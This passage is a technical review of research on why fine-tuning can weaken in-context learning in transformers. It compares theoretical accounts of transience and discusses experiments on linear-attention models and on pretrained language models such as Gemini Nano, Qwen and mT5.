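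Label noise can also determine whether copying a label from the context or memorizing it works better. Suppose there are two labels, and each label is wrong with probability p. If errors in the context and in the query are independent, copying fails with probability 2p(1 − p), and memorizing the usual label fails with probability p. For p = 0.1, these rates are 18% and 10%, so memorizing is more accurate. If the same error affects both labels, copying never fails, while memorizing fails 10% of the time. A prompt containing a new fact and a question about it resembles the second case, because the correct answer changes whenever the stated fact does.

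### What the gate implies for fine-tuning

Suppose a pretrained model with a working h is trained repeatedly on a few questions without any helpful context. When the correct label is missing from the context, the loss of h is log(1/ε), or 6.9 in the worked example. Guessing evenly among ten labels would give a loss of only 2.3, so the gate should switch to the memorizer on these questions at once, even before the memorizer has learned anything. A few hundred repetitions should be enough to memorize the answers.

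It is less certain what happens when a prompt contradicts a memorized answer. An ideal gate would compare the two predictors on the fine-tuning data, where the question has only one correct answer, and would select memory whatever the context contained. That would be a local loss, like the one in Gemini Nano. But the fine-tuning data never pairs the question with a contradicting statement, so if the gate had an independent setting for every sequence, fine-tuning would leave its setting for that prompt unchanged. Even a local loss therefore requires the gate to generalize from the question alone to the same question with a context.

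A gate set separately for each input does not directly explain a general loss of in-context learning. For an unfamiliar person or task, the memorizer has learned nothing useful and h works as before, so the gate should still select the context. But if the gate varies smoothly across inputs, the loss could spread to similar prompts. For example, after training on people's home cities, the model might follow its context less when asked where other people live, and this effect should weaken as the questions become less similar to those in training.

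The same difficulty already arises in training from scratch, where Kapl and colleagues saw in-context learning decline on reserved characters. A memorizer has no stored answers for those characters, so a strictly separate gate would have kept using the context for them.

### Learning speeds and regularization

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) explain transience with two independent parts whose outputs are added, so memory and context need not compete for a gate or for space in the network. In their task, a one-layer transformer sees 100 labeled items, drawn from a fixed set of K item-label pairs, and must label a copy of one of them. In their simplified version of this network, a feed-forward part memorizes the pairs, and an attention part copies the label of the matching item. Two numbers describe the attention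 part: how sharply it matches items, and the weight, w, that the copied label receives.

The two parts affect each other only through the training loss. Whichever learns faster holds back the other, because once one part predicts the answers, little error is left for the other to learn from. Copying improves very slowly at first and then abruptly, after a time proportional to the length of the context. The time needed to memorize grows roughly as K^0.7, where K is the number of pairs. In-context learning therefore comes first when there are many pairs, but never forms when there are few, because memorization finishes first. From these rates, Nguyen and Reddy predicted that the number of pairs at which the outcome changes should grow as context length to the power 1.43. They measured 1.41 in the full transformer, which is good evidence for their explanation of how in-context learning arises.

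Their explanation of how it fades needs an additional ingredient. After in-context learning has formed, the loss is approximately

m × e^(−w) + λw²/2

where m measures how much the feed-forward part has yet to memorize and λ is the strength of a penalty on large w. The factor e^(−w) is small, so memorization continues only very slowly. If λ is zero, w keeps growing and in-context learning never fades. If λ is above zero, w settles at the point where the benefit of copying balances the penalty. As memory improves, m shrinks, the benefit shrinks with it, and w sinks toward zero. Memory makes copying redundant, and the penalty then removes it.

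Nguyen and Reddy found that in-context learning was transient in their transformer when they penalized the attention weights more heavily than the feed-forward weights. In 2023, Singh and colleagues ran experiments that penalized one part of the network at a time. Their results agree only partly, because in-context learning also faded without any added penalty, which should not happen under the simplified model. Regularization is probably one of several causes of transience.

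This account predicts that fine-tuning will weaken in-context learning early on the fine-tuned questions and much later, if at all, on other prompts. The model would quickly memorize a handful of question-and-answer pairs, and copying could not slow this down if the questions came without context. Because the outputs add, a strong memorized signal would outweigh the copied answer on those questions while the copying part was still intact. A general loss would require w to shrink, which would happen only gradually and only under a penalty on the weights. Because w applies to every input, in-context learning would then weaken on all prompts at once. Fine-tuning without such a penalty should preserve general in-context learning. Adding the answer to each fine-tuning prompt should also preserve it, because the copying part would stay useful and memorization would nearly stop.

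### A trade between loss and complexity

A third explanation is that training favours simple solutions at first and more accurate ones later. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies this on a regression task. Each sequence contains 16 pairs of x and y, where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights define the task, and they come from a fixed set of M tasks. A general solution, ridge regression, estimates the weights from the examples and works for any task. A specialized solution considers only the M training tasks and averages those that fit the examples. It has a lower training loss than ridge regression but fails on new tasks.

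The specialized solution still uses the prompt to identify which task applies, so it is more like the hybrid strategy in the two-layer transformers (choosing among the labels in the prompt) than like answering from memory alone. In these experiments, the ability to learn a new task from the prompt fades.

With between 16 and 128 training tasks, two-layer transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved to the specialized solution, so their error on new tasks fell and later rose. With 362 tasks or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there. To explain this, Carroll and colleagues borrow a result from Bayesian statistics about how the preferred solution changes as data accumulates. After n samples, the simpler solution remains preferable as long as

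log(n)/n > (loss gap)/(complexity gap)

The left side falls as n grows, so the more accurate solution eventually prevails. Complexity here is roughly the number of parameters a solution effectively uses. In the trained transformers, the estimated complexity of the specialized solution rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the number where transience began, as the explanation requires.

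The formula describes Bayesian inference, but transformers learn by gradient descent, so Carroll and colleagues treat the correspondence as a qualitative guide to a principle that nobody has yet identified. They also note that, according to the formula, the specialized solution should always win in the end, yet it never did when there were many training tasks. Limited capacity or insufficient training could be responsible, but their analysis was inconclusive.

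*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns the same idea into a quantitative model. It treats a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor, and calculates the odds in favour of memorizing after t training steps:

log-odds = γt^(1−a) × (loss gap) − (complexity gap)

The paper estimates complexity by how far standard compression programs can shrink the code and data that each predictor needs. The model has only three fitted numbers for each kind of task: a, γ and an exponent in the complexity gap. It reproduced transformers' predictions very closely on three kinds of task, including in runs not used for fitting. It also correctly predicted that the time until transience grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. When both predictors have nearly the same loss, the predicted time becomes extremely long, which agrees with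 the persistence of in-context learning when matching examples were identical.

Transformers with wider feed-forward layers memorized more readily, and their fitted complexity penalty was smaller. Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning decline more gently in wider models, but they widened the vectors that pass between layers, so the two results don't strictly conflict. They do show that model size alone is too coarse a measure for predicting transience.

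The weight on the memorizing predictor depends on training time and the number of tasks, not on the input. Extended to fine-tuning, this suggests that in-context learning would be lost on every prompt. A few repeated examples are simple to memorize, so the complexity gap is small and the single weight soon shifts toward memorizing. This inference is uncertain because the paper tested its formula only on sequences built from the training tasks, so its accuracy on new tasks is unknown. It is also unclear how much the pretraining data should count. If pretraining and fine-tuning data were weighted equally, a short fine-tuning run would barely change the odds.

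Both papers also compare only two solutions, and a pretrained model has at least one more. It could keep its general method and add a short list of exceptions for the fine-tuned questions. That would fit the new data as well as memorizing does and add very little complexity. If training favours simple solutions that fit, the model should learn this one, and it would lose in-context learning only locally, on the fine-tuned questions. The same principle can therefore predict either local or general loss, depending on which solutions one considers.

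### Transience as underfitting

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* rejects the assumption, shared by all the accounts so far, that the general and memorizing solutions are distinct and that training leads to one or the other. It studies kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between inputs and never changes how it represents them. Kernel regression cannot form induction heads or any other circuit, yet on the same regression task it first generalizes to new tasks and later memorizes the training tasks.

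The explanation is that the memorizing solution can be written as a sum of polynomial terms, and kernel regression learns the simple terms first. It begins by predicting from the average of the training tasks. It then learns a term of degree three, which multiplies each x in the context by its y, adds up the products, and uses the total to predict the new value. This gives a crude estimate of the task from the examples, and it works for any task. The remaining terms have higher degrees and pull the estimate toward the nearest training task. The general solution is therefore approximately the memorizing solution without these higher-degree terms. Error on new tasks is lowest when the model has learned the third-degree term and little else.

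This also means that the number of training tasks matters only indirectly. The complicated terms depend on how far the tasks deviate from a normal distribution, and a larger sample usually deviates less. In one demonstration, the researchers picked four tasks by hand so that their average and spread matched the normal distribution. Trained on these tasks, a model with fixed random features, closely related to kernel regression, kept generalizing through a billion training samples.

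They then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, using 256 training tasks in every case. Ordinary tasks led to memorization. When the researchers removed the tasks' fourth-order deviation from normality, the transformer generalized until the end of training. Reducing that deviation to 0.3 of its usual size postponed memorization. This is a strong result because the theory doesn't include circuits, yet its prediction held in transformers, which can form them. It doesn't rule out competition between circuits, which could be how a transformer learns the more complicated terms.

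The theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. The paper predicts, but does not try to show, that the general solution is also a simplified version of the memorizing one in other settings. This is far from obvious for the Omniglot task, because copying a label from the prompt does not look like an unfinished version of a memorized table of labels for 1,600 characters. Singh and colleagues also used layer-swapping experiments to trace the change to specific attention heads.

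The underfitting account predicts, again by inference, the order in which fine-tuning would change a model. Fine-tuning replaces the old target with the memorizing solution for the new data, and the model would first learn the simplest parts of the difference between the two targets. In the regression task, the simplest part is a shift toward the average of the new tasks, which affects every prompt. A language model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset would likewise drift first toward what its new answers have in common, such as their topic or form, and learn the individual answers later. General loss would come before local loss, the reverse of the order implied by learning speeds. Running both kinds of test at several points during fine-tuning would distinguish the two accounts.

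## Experiments and proofs on small in-context learners that are then fine-tuned

Theories of transience start with an untrained network, so they apply to fine-tuning only by extension. Lee and colleagues analyse fine-tuning directly. They take a very small model that has already learned to use examples, train it further on one task, and work out which weights would be best at each stage. The model is simple enough to identify exactly which part of it fine-tuning destroys, and under what conditions.

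### A one-layer model of in-context learning

Each task is a linear regression, as in Carroll and colleagues' study, with y = θ·x plus random noise, where x is a list of d numbers and the list θ defines the task. A few-shot prompt contains n pairs of x and y that share one θ, followed by the query. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query.

The model is a single layer of linear attention. Ordinary attention passes its similarity scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention uses the raw scores, which makes exact solutions possible. Leaving out weights that stay at zero, the model's answer is

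ŷ = 1/(n+1) × Σ (v·xᵢ + w yᵢ) × (q + xᵢ·Mx)

The sum runs over the n examples and the query, whose missing y counts as zero. The first bracket sets what each position contributes, which is the product of its input with a stored vector v, plus its label times w. The second bracket sets how much attention the position receives. It contains the constant q and a comparison of the query with the position's input through the matrix M. In transformer terms, v and w belong to the value matrix, and q and M belong to the query-key matrix.

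Lee and colleagues pretrain the model on random tasks, always with examples in the prompt. Random tasks leave nothing to memorize, so in the best solution v and q are zero. If the inputs are standardized and the prompts very long, w is 1 and M multiplies each example's input by the query. The model's output is the average of the labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. With enough examples, this average approaches θ·x for any θ. Without examples, there are no labels to average, so the model outputs zero.

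This is a narrow kind of in-context learning even before fine-tuning. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) studies a similar layer and finds that the trained model handles new tasks but not a change in the distribution of inputs in the examples.

### Why fine-tuning removes the comparison

Fine-tuning uses a single task, θ₀, and only zero-shot prompts. With nothing but the query in the prompt, the formula shrinks to

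ŷ = (v·x) × (q + x·Mx)

The correct answer, apart from noise, is θ₀·x. If all the weights can change, the model can match it exactly by setting v to cθ₀, q to 1/c and M to zero, for any positive c. M has to be zero because the model also compares the query with itself. In the pretrained model, x·Mx is the squared length of x, so keeping M would make the model's answer depend on the length of the input in a way that the correct answer does not. The comparison therefore causes errors, and fine-tuning has to remove it to lower the training loss.

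But only M lets the model give more attention to examples that resemble the query. When M is zero, every position gets equal attention, and the examples' contributions cancel out as their number grows. The memorized answer also shrinks, because it comes from the query's own position, which gets 1/(n + 1) of the attention when there are n examples. With 20 examples, it has 1/21 of its zero-shot strength. Given many examples, the model outputs roughly zero on every task, including the one it was fine-tuned on.

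This loss is general, and the wrong answers are not the memorized ones, whereas in Gemini Nano memorized cities replaced the cities in the prompt. The dilution of memory is probably specific to linear attention, since softmax attention could concentrate on the query's own position. Still, the result shows that storing a task in the weights can ruin in-context learning without producing the memorized errors that a conflict test is designed to detect.

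The outcome is different if fine-tuning changes only the value matrix. With q fixed at zero and M intact, the best choice of v is θ₀/(d+4). The zero-shot answer is then θ₀·x multiplied by the squared length of x and divided by d + 4, which is too small for short inputs and too large for long ones. But the model can still compare examples with the query, and it keeps w, the weight on the examples' labels. Zero-shot prompts contain no labels, so many values of w are equally good for the zero-shot loss, and Lee and colleagues choose the one closest to the pretrained model. Given many examples of a task θ, this model answers approximately θ·x + θ₀·x/(d+4), which is the right answer plus a small error from the memorized task.

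### The size of the loss

The table gives the mean squared error for inputs of five numbers, a noise variance of 0.1 and a θ₀ of length 1. The lowest possible error is 0.1, and always answering zero gives an error of 1.1. The opposite task is −θ₀, which reverses the sign of every answer. The columns for 20 examples use the same formulas for a model with w = 0.77, pretrained on 20-example prompts. For full fine-tuning, these columns use c = 0.52, the value Lee and colleagues used to match their trained model.

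| Model | Zero-shot, target task | Unlimited examples, target task | Unlimited examples, opposite task | 20 examples, target task | 20 examples, opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| Value matrix fine-tuned | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Value matrix fine-tuned, with added few-shot loss | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

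Full fine-tuning improves zero-shot performance but weakens in-context learning. With 20 examples, the fully tuned model does worse than if it always answered zero, because the examples add random errors that have not yet averaged out. The value-only model loses far less of its in-context learning, although "preserved" slightly overstates the result, since its error on the opposite task rises from 0.35 to 0.40. Its zero-shot error is also about three times that of the fully tuned model.

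In the last row, the fine-tuning data also includes prompts with examples of θ₀. With unlimited examples, v already supplies one ninth of the correct answer on the target task, so the best w is 8/9 instead of 1. On the opposite task, the labels contribute −8/9 of θ₀·x but the memory in v contributes +1/9, so the answer falls short by 2/9. Lee and colleagues prove that the error caused by tuning w to the target task grows with (1 − ρ)², where ρ measures how similar another task of the same size is to the target. ρ is 1 for the same task, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the opposite. Tuning w therefore adds error on every other task of that size, but a quarter as much on an unrelated task as on the opposite one.

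To check the theory, Lee and colleagues trained linear attention models by gradient descent with these settings, and the errors on the target task matched the formulas. Of the fine-tuned models, the one with only its value weights tuned, without the few-shot loss, had the lowest error on the opposite task. Tuning all the weights on both kinds of prompt gave low error on the target task but a higher few-shot error on the opposite task. Models with separate query and key matrices, or with two attention heads, showed similar trends.

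The measured loss of in-context learning can depend on how many examples the test includes. With one or two examples, even the pretrained model does worse than with none, because two noisy pairs give little information about five unknown numbers. A test this short could miss the loss or exaggerate it.

The analysis compares only the best solutions and doesn't follow training between them, but the zero-shot formula suggests the order in which the parameters change. At the start v is zero, so changing q or M has no effect on the answer, and only v begins to change. M becomes a source of error only after v has grown. The model should therefore store the task first and lose its general ability later, and a short fine-tuning run might end near the value-only solution.

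### A test in a language model

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights, on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The training answers included reasoning written by GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, and added them to either all the attention matrices or only one kind. For each variant, they kept the learning rate that gave the best humanities score with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot). The table shows percent accuracy with no examples and with seven.

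| Matrices tuned | Humanities, zero-shot | Humanities, 7-shot | STEM, zero-shot | STEM, 7-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Query only | 66.1 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 71.2 |
| Key only | 66.4 | 69.1 | 70.8 | 74.1 |
| Value only | 70.2 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Value only, with added few-shot loss | 69.6 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 65.3 |

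Before fine-tuning, seven in-context examples raised the humanities score by 6.5 percentage points. After full fine-tuning, they lowered it by 3.2, much as the theory predicts. With value-only tuning, the model learned the humanities questions at least as well as with full tuning, and its 7-shot STEM score barely changed. Full tuning lowered that STEM score by 5 points.

Other results fit the theory less well. In the theory, changing the query-key matrix harms in-context learning, yet tuning only the keys reduced the 7-shot humanities score less than tuning only the values, and it raised the STEM score. The key-only model had also gained less on zero-shot humanities questions, so it may simply have changed less. In social sciences, tuning only the values reduced 7-shot accuracy slightly more than full tuning did (2.5 points against 2.1).

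It is also unclear how much of the decline is a loss of in-context learning. Adding the few-shot loss reduced 7-shot STEM accuracy by 6.5 points, which Lee and colleagues interpret as the predicted harm to other tasks. But zero-shot STEM accuracy fell by 18.4 points in the same model, so this model gained far more from examples than the untuned model did. Its knowledge of STEM, or its way of answering such questions, apparently declined more than its use of the prompt. The test set had only 1,000 questions across four subject areas. The reported standard errors come from running each model three times, so they do not capture how much the results would vary with other questions or another round of training.

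MMLU examples may also do little more than show the model how to answer, since it has probably met such questions before. Lee and colleagues therefore changed the correct answer to whichever of four ranges contained the question's word count. The untuned model scored 26.7% without examples, close to guessing. With seven examples, value-only tuning scored 47.8% and full tuning 46.6%. Value-only tuning did better, as predicted, but by only 1.2 points, and without a 7-shot score for the untuned model one can't tell how much either method had weakened in-context learning. Lee and colleagues call the language-model results illustrative rather than conclusive.

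### How closely this matches transience

Unlike the sequences in the bursty from-scratch runs, the fine-tuning prompts contain no examples, so in-context learning cannot lower the loss. A theorem about this case does not explain why in-context learning also faded in those runs, where every sequence contained a usable example.

Prompts without examples remove the training pressure to keep in-context learning, but they are not enough to cause its loss. If every zero-shot fine-tuning question came from a new random task, the best answer would be zero, which the pretrained model already gives, so training would not push M away from its pretrained value. In this model, M disappears only because there is a fixed task to store and the comparison interferes with storing it. This resembles the two-layer transformers, where the memory strategy took over first-layer heads that in-context learning needed.

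Fine-tuning on θ₀ with examples in every prompt and no zero-shot prompts brings the model closer to the from-scratch setting. Lee and colleagues don't analyse this case, but the same formula for ŷ covers it. With unlimited examples, the pretrained solution already has the lowest possible error, so no change can reduce it. With 20 examples, the labels give only a noisy estimate of the task, but the weights can store it exactly. If only the value matrix can change, the best solution has v at about 1.07θ₀ and w at about −0.54. The error on the target task falls from 0.35 to 0.24, and the error on the opposite task rises to about 9.

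The best w is negative only because the average includes the query's own position. Without that position, it would be zero, and the model would ignore the labels. If the labels also had no noise, memory would lose its advantage, and nothing would push w down. This parallels the from-scratch finding that in-context learning persisted when the matching example was identical to the query. The shift from labels to memory would also be slow, because it barely alters the error at each step. Here the model loses in-context learning on prompts that always contain useful examples, for much the same reason as in transience.

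This calculation also implies that training only the value matrix protects in-context learning when the prompts lack labels, because w can then stay where it is, but not when the model sees many examples of one unchanging task. The shared-cause view would therefore fit some kinds of fine-tuning better than others, even within this small model.

The two settings still differ in how the general ability arises. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports that transformers trained from scratch on very few regression tasks learn the specialized solution from the start. They therefore have no general solution to lose. A model trained from scratch on θ₀ alone would presumably do the same. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the general ability rises and then falls because the training data switch from endless random tasks to a single task. Neither dataset would be expected to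 produce transience by itself.

### Other small models with a second training stage

Few studies train a synthetic in-context learner and then fine-tune it on memorizable data. The closest in design is a cognitive science paper, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024), which studies whether one network can reproduce two kinds of human learning: fast inference of rules and slow learning by trial and error. Russin and colleagues first trained small transformers on many categorization tasks, so that the networks learned to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, and then fine-tuned the networks on one fixed task.

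That task had two categories and 64 items, each with two features. The networks learned from 32 labeled items and were tested on the rest. In the rule-like version, one feature determined the category, as in the earlier training tasks. In the rotated version, the category depended on both features together, a pattern the networks had not learned to infer from examples.

When the rule-like items came in blocks, one category after the other, the network was nearly perfect from the first step, and its errors were so small that fine-tuning hardly changed the weights. In the rotated version, in-context learning failed, and the larger errors led to much more in-weights learning. When the rotated items came in blocks, the network forgot the first category while training on the second. A second task, in which the networks learned the positions of colored animals on a grid, gave the same pattern.

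These results suggest that useful context protects a model during fine-tuning by leaving little error for the weights to learn from. The two parts of Nguyen and Reddy's model slow each other's learning in the same way. This protection may not last, because the from-scratch models also made very few errors while in-context learning was strong, yet lost it over millions of further steps. Russin and colleagues mainly tracked accuracy on the task being learned, which does not show whether the networks could still learn other tasks from a prompt.

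Other work shows that fine-tuning can preserve in-context learning or even create it. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tracks in-context and in-weights learning during fine-tuning with examples in the prompt. When those examples resembled the query, in-context learning stayed about the same or improved. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), small transformers first learn facts about individual subjects, each with several attributes. After pretraining, they can recall these facts but can't use a few subject-attribute pairs in a prompt to work out which attribute to give for a new subject. They learn to do this during fine-tuning, and form an internal representation of the attribute type that the examples share. This skill combines stored facts with information from the prompt, so one kind of learning can increase without weakening the other.

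*Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning* (2025) includes an experiment on a regression transformer much closer to Lee and colleagues' model. The transformer first learns to infer functions of one class from examples, then trains on a new class, with or without additional prompts meant to guide its learning. The experiment compares how well the different prompts help the model learn the new class. Because the model still has to infer each function from the examples, the experiment doesn't create the conflict that matters here, between inferring an answer from the prompt and recalling a fixed one.

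A more direct test would be to take an Omniglot transformer at the peak of its in-context learning and fine-tune copies on a small set of new characters. Some copies would train on fixed labels with a matching example in every prompt, some on the same labels without examples, and some on labels that change between sequences. Testing all the copies on characters used in neither pretraining nor fine-tuning would separate the effect of memorizable labels from the effect of missing examples.

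## Experiments that fine-tune pretrained language models

Researchers can seldom control what a pretrained language model has already learned, but they can choose what it memorizes during fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions such as "Where does Kaitlyn live? Only give the name of the city." Four questions were about people with ordinary names who lived in real cities, and four were about people with invented names who lived in invented cities. The questions contained no clues to the answers, so the model could learn the answers only by memorizing them.

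The fine-tuned model learned six of the eight pairs: all four with ordinary names and two with invented names. Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of the questions correctly.

For the conflict test, the researchers put a statement such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg" before each question. Kjheergg is another invented city that does not appear in the fine-tuning data. The untuned model answered "Kjheergg" every time, with a probability of almost 1. The table shows how the tuned model answered, with probabilities converted from the log-probabilities in the paper's appendix.

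| Name | City in the fine-tuning data | Pair learned? | Answer when the prompt says Kjheergg | Probability of Kjheergg | Probability of the fine-tuning city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitlyn | Kingston | yes | Kingston | 8% | 89% |
| Trrrrqe | Qtbnaaa | yes | Qtbnaaa | below 0.001% | almost 100% |
| Cxx1h | Lkkl | yes | Kxxh | 16% | 0.04% |
| Wiesa | Warsaw | yes | Kjee | 22% | below 0.001% |
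| Liz | London | yes | Kjheergg | 93% | below 0.001% |
| Benjamin | Buenos Aires | yes | Kjheergg | 96% | below 0.001% |
| Vzbiik | Plooqujhd | no | Kjheergg | 74% | below 0.001% |
| Mmojkr | Nwops | no | Kjheergg | 96% | below 0.001% |

The model followed the prompt in four cases and gave the memorized city in two. In the other two it answered "Kxxh" and "Kjee", which look like failed attempts to copy "Kjheergg". It assigned the memorized cities very low probabilities in both of these cases (about 1 in 4 million for Warsaw). Competition with memory explains the answers "Kingston" and "Qtbnaaa" well, but it doesn't obviously explain the garbled names. Fine-tuning may have made the model worse at copying unusual strings.

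Chan and colleagues add that even where the model followed the prompt, the memorized answer had become more probable than before fine-tuning. Some of these increases are too small to matter. For example, London became about 600 times as likely as an answer for Liz, but its probability was still about 1 in 90 million.

All four failures involved pairs that the model had learned, as expected if memorization caused them. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only eight questions. If the four failures had fallen on them at random, all four would have involved the six learned pairs about one time in five. Firm memorization also did not always override the prompt. Without a conflicting statement, the model was almost certain of all four real cities, yet Kingston was the only one it gave instead of the city in the prompt.

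The measured loss also depended on which city the prompt named. When the prompt named Toronto, the tuned model almost always followed it, although it still placed Wiesa in Warsaw. When the prompt said that a person lived in England, the model usually answered "London", combining the prompt with general knowledge. A strange name like Kjheergg therefore makes the loss look larger than a familiar one. Adding a sentence about the weather between the statement and the question made the memorized cities much less likely. The longer prompt looked less like the fine-tuning questions, so this result fits the gating model, which implies that the loss is local.

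### What the Gemini Nano experiment leaves out

Chan and colleagues measured memorization directly and found a loss of in-context learning, at least for people in the fine-tuning data. They did not ask about anyone else, which would have shown whether the model still used statements about strangers or had become worse at using any statement placed before this kind of question. They also compared the model only before and after fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether the failures appeared while the model was learning the pairs.

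The experiment also has no control for the form of the training data. The controls that would help with an Omniglot transformer would also help here. One copy of the model could be trained with a different city each time, and another with the correct city in every prompt. Without these controls, one can't tell whether the failures came from the fixed pairs, the one-word answers or the short prompts.

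### Examples that do not help

*Contrast Matters* comes closer to a controlled comparison because it varies how useful the context is while keeping the task the same. The researchers fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, mainly to translate from English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German. They trained some copies without examples and others with up to five worked examples in the prompt, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the sentence being translated.

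The examples in the test prompts ranged from unrelated sentences to a paraphrase of the test sentence with its correct translation. When a close match was available, models fine-tuned without examples did worse than the untuned models. Models fine-tuned with random examples did even worse, and in almost every setting their accuracy barely changed as the examples became more relevant. Fine-tuning with unrelated examples therefore harmed in-context learning more than fine-tuning without examples. The same thing happened when the models learned to write database queries.

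Three probes followed the change during training. The in-weights probe compares the model's output when the prompt contains random examples with its output when there are none. A high score means that the examples made little difference. The in-context probe puts a paraphrase of the test sentence, with the correct translation, among random examples and calculates

score = Σ K(x, xⱼ) × sim(ŷ, yⱼ) / Σ K(x, xⱼ)

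where x is the test sentence, ŷ is the model's output, and xⱼ and yⱼ are an example and its translation. K measures how alike two inputs are, and sim how alike two translations are. The score is high when the output resembles the translations of the most relevant examples. The third probe pairs the examples with the wrong translations, to see whether the model copies from the prompt regardless of relevance.

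With random examples, the in-weights score rose during training while the in-context score steadily fell. With similar examples, the in-weights score was lower and the models were more inclined to copy blindly. Small transformers showed a similar trade-off, with in-context learning also suffering when some training sequences lacked the query's character. Both fine-tuning conditions used the same answer format and had examples in the prompt, so neither factor can explain the difference. The conditions differed in whether the examples helped. This supports one part of the shared-cause view, that training weakens the use of context when the model can answer from its weights alone.

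The evidence for memorization is weaker. *Contrast Matters* did not test whether the models had memorized their training sentences, and a high in-weights score can reflect general translation skill as easily as stored sentence pairs. A model that translates well should give the same output whether or not its prompt contains irrelevant examples. The fall in the in-context score is harder to explain by improved skill. A model that ignored the examples but translated better would tend to score higher, because the correct translation is among them.

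The loss of in-context learning extended to new sentences, including legal and religious texts unlike the training data, so it was not confined to memorized inputs. But every test used the task the model had been tuned on, so the results do not show whether a model tuned to translate into Tamil also learned less from examples of an unrelated task.

The researchers prevented most of the loss by training on a mixture of prompts with random examples, prompts with similar examples, and prompts with one relevant example among random ones. They also added paraphrases of the target sentence to some prompts, and accuracy on the closest matches fell when they left these out. The mixture worked about equally well when anywhere from 10% to 50% of the prompts had related examples, so an occasional useful example was apparently enough to keep the models using context.

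*Contrast Matters* cites *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2025) as further evidence that fine-tuning weakens in-context learning. In that paper, Sachin Goyal and colleagues ask why instruction tuning may fail to improve a model's reliance on context. Weaker reliance on context is compatible with either view, so a decline alone cannot show whether memorization is responsible.

### Documents that make memory less necessary

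If in-weights and in-context learning trade off during fine-tuning, a model should learn less in its weights when its context is very useful. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tested this on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law or psychology. Every training prompt contained eight documents, of which none, four or all eight came from the same field as the question. This varied how informative the documents were while keeping their number and the form of the answer the same.

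The researchers then tested the models on new questions from the same field, with documents supporting the correct answer, documents supporting a wrong one, or no documents. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents were correct, but they did worse without documents and were more easily misled by incorrect ones. These differences held across model sizes and fields.

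Uzunoglu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why this can happen. Suppose that τ is the task and W the weights. The mutual information I(W; τ) measures how much the weights reveal about the task. Let Iₖ(ρ) be the least information that the weights must hold for a model with context size k to keep its expected loss at ρ or below. Then for any larger context size m,

Iₘ(ρ) ≤ Iₖ(ρ)

The proof is that a model with the longer context can ignore the extra part and do what the model with the shorter context did, using the same weights, so it never needs to store more. This shows that longer context can reduce what the weights need to hold, but not that training will take advantage of this. It also doesn't show that a model which stores more must use its context less, which the shared-cause view depends on.

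Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that when all eight documents were relevant, the training signal shifted from the feed-forward layers toward the attention layers, compared with tuning on questions alone. The difference was statistically significant in 19 of 20 comparisons. They then trained three of the smaller models on relevant documents, updating either only the feed-forward layers or only the attention layers. Models with updated feed-forward layers did better without documents and lost less accuracy when documents were wrong. Models with updated attention layers made better use of correct documents but were more easily misled by wrong ones. This agrees with the from-scratch experiments, in which penalizing large weights in the feed-forward layers slowed the decline of in-context learning.

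The study is good evidence of a trade-off, but the ability that declined was answering without context, so it shows neither a local nor a general loss of in-context learning. The study also compares fine-tuned models with each other, so although a model trained with irrelevant documents used context less than one trained with relevant documents, this doesn't show that it used context less than before fine-tuning.

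Uzunoglu and colleagues inferred the change in stored knowledge from accuracy on new questions, which depends heavily on what the models had learned in pretraining. A lower score without documents could mean that the model stored less during fine-tuning, or that it had come to rely on documents for answers and no longer fully used its stored knowledge.

The trade-off does not appear on every task either. When the same researchers trained small models from scratch, prompts with more worked examples made the models depend more on the examples for simple operations on bits or strings, but not for arithmetic modulo 10 (keeping only the last digit). The average size of the training gradient fell only on the tasks where dependence grew. The researchers take this to mean that models come to rely on examples when doing so is easier than learning the rule. If so, supplying useful context should protect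 in-context learning in some kinds of fine-tuning more than in others.

### A collapse in answer format

The best-known case of general loss has a different explanation: the model kept giving the answers it had learned in fine-tuning. In 2022, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a model with 13 billion weights, on RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another and accepts only "True" or "False" as answers. They then gave the model other tasks with a single worked example in the prompt. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, 90% of its answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, so were over 99% of its answers on English–German translation.

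The table gives scores with one example in the test prompt. CB, a test similar to RTE, uses accuracy, and TriviaQA uses the percentage of exact matches. The other two use standard measures of overlap with a reference text. Wang and colleagues propose two-stage tuning as the remedy.

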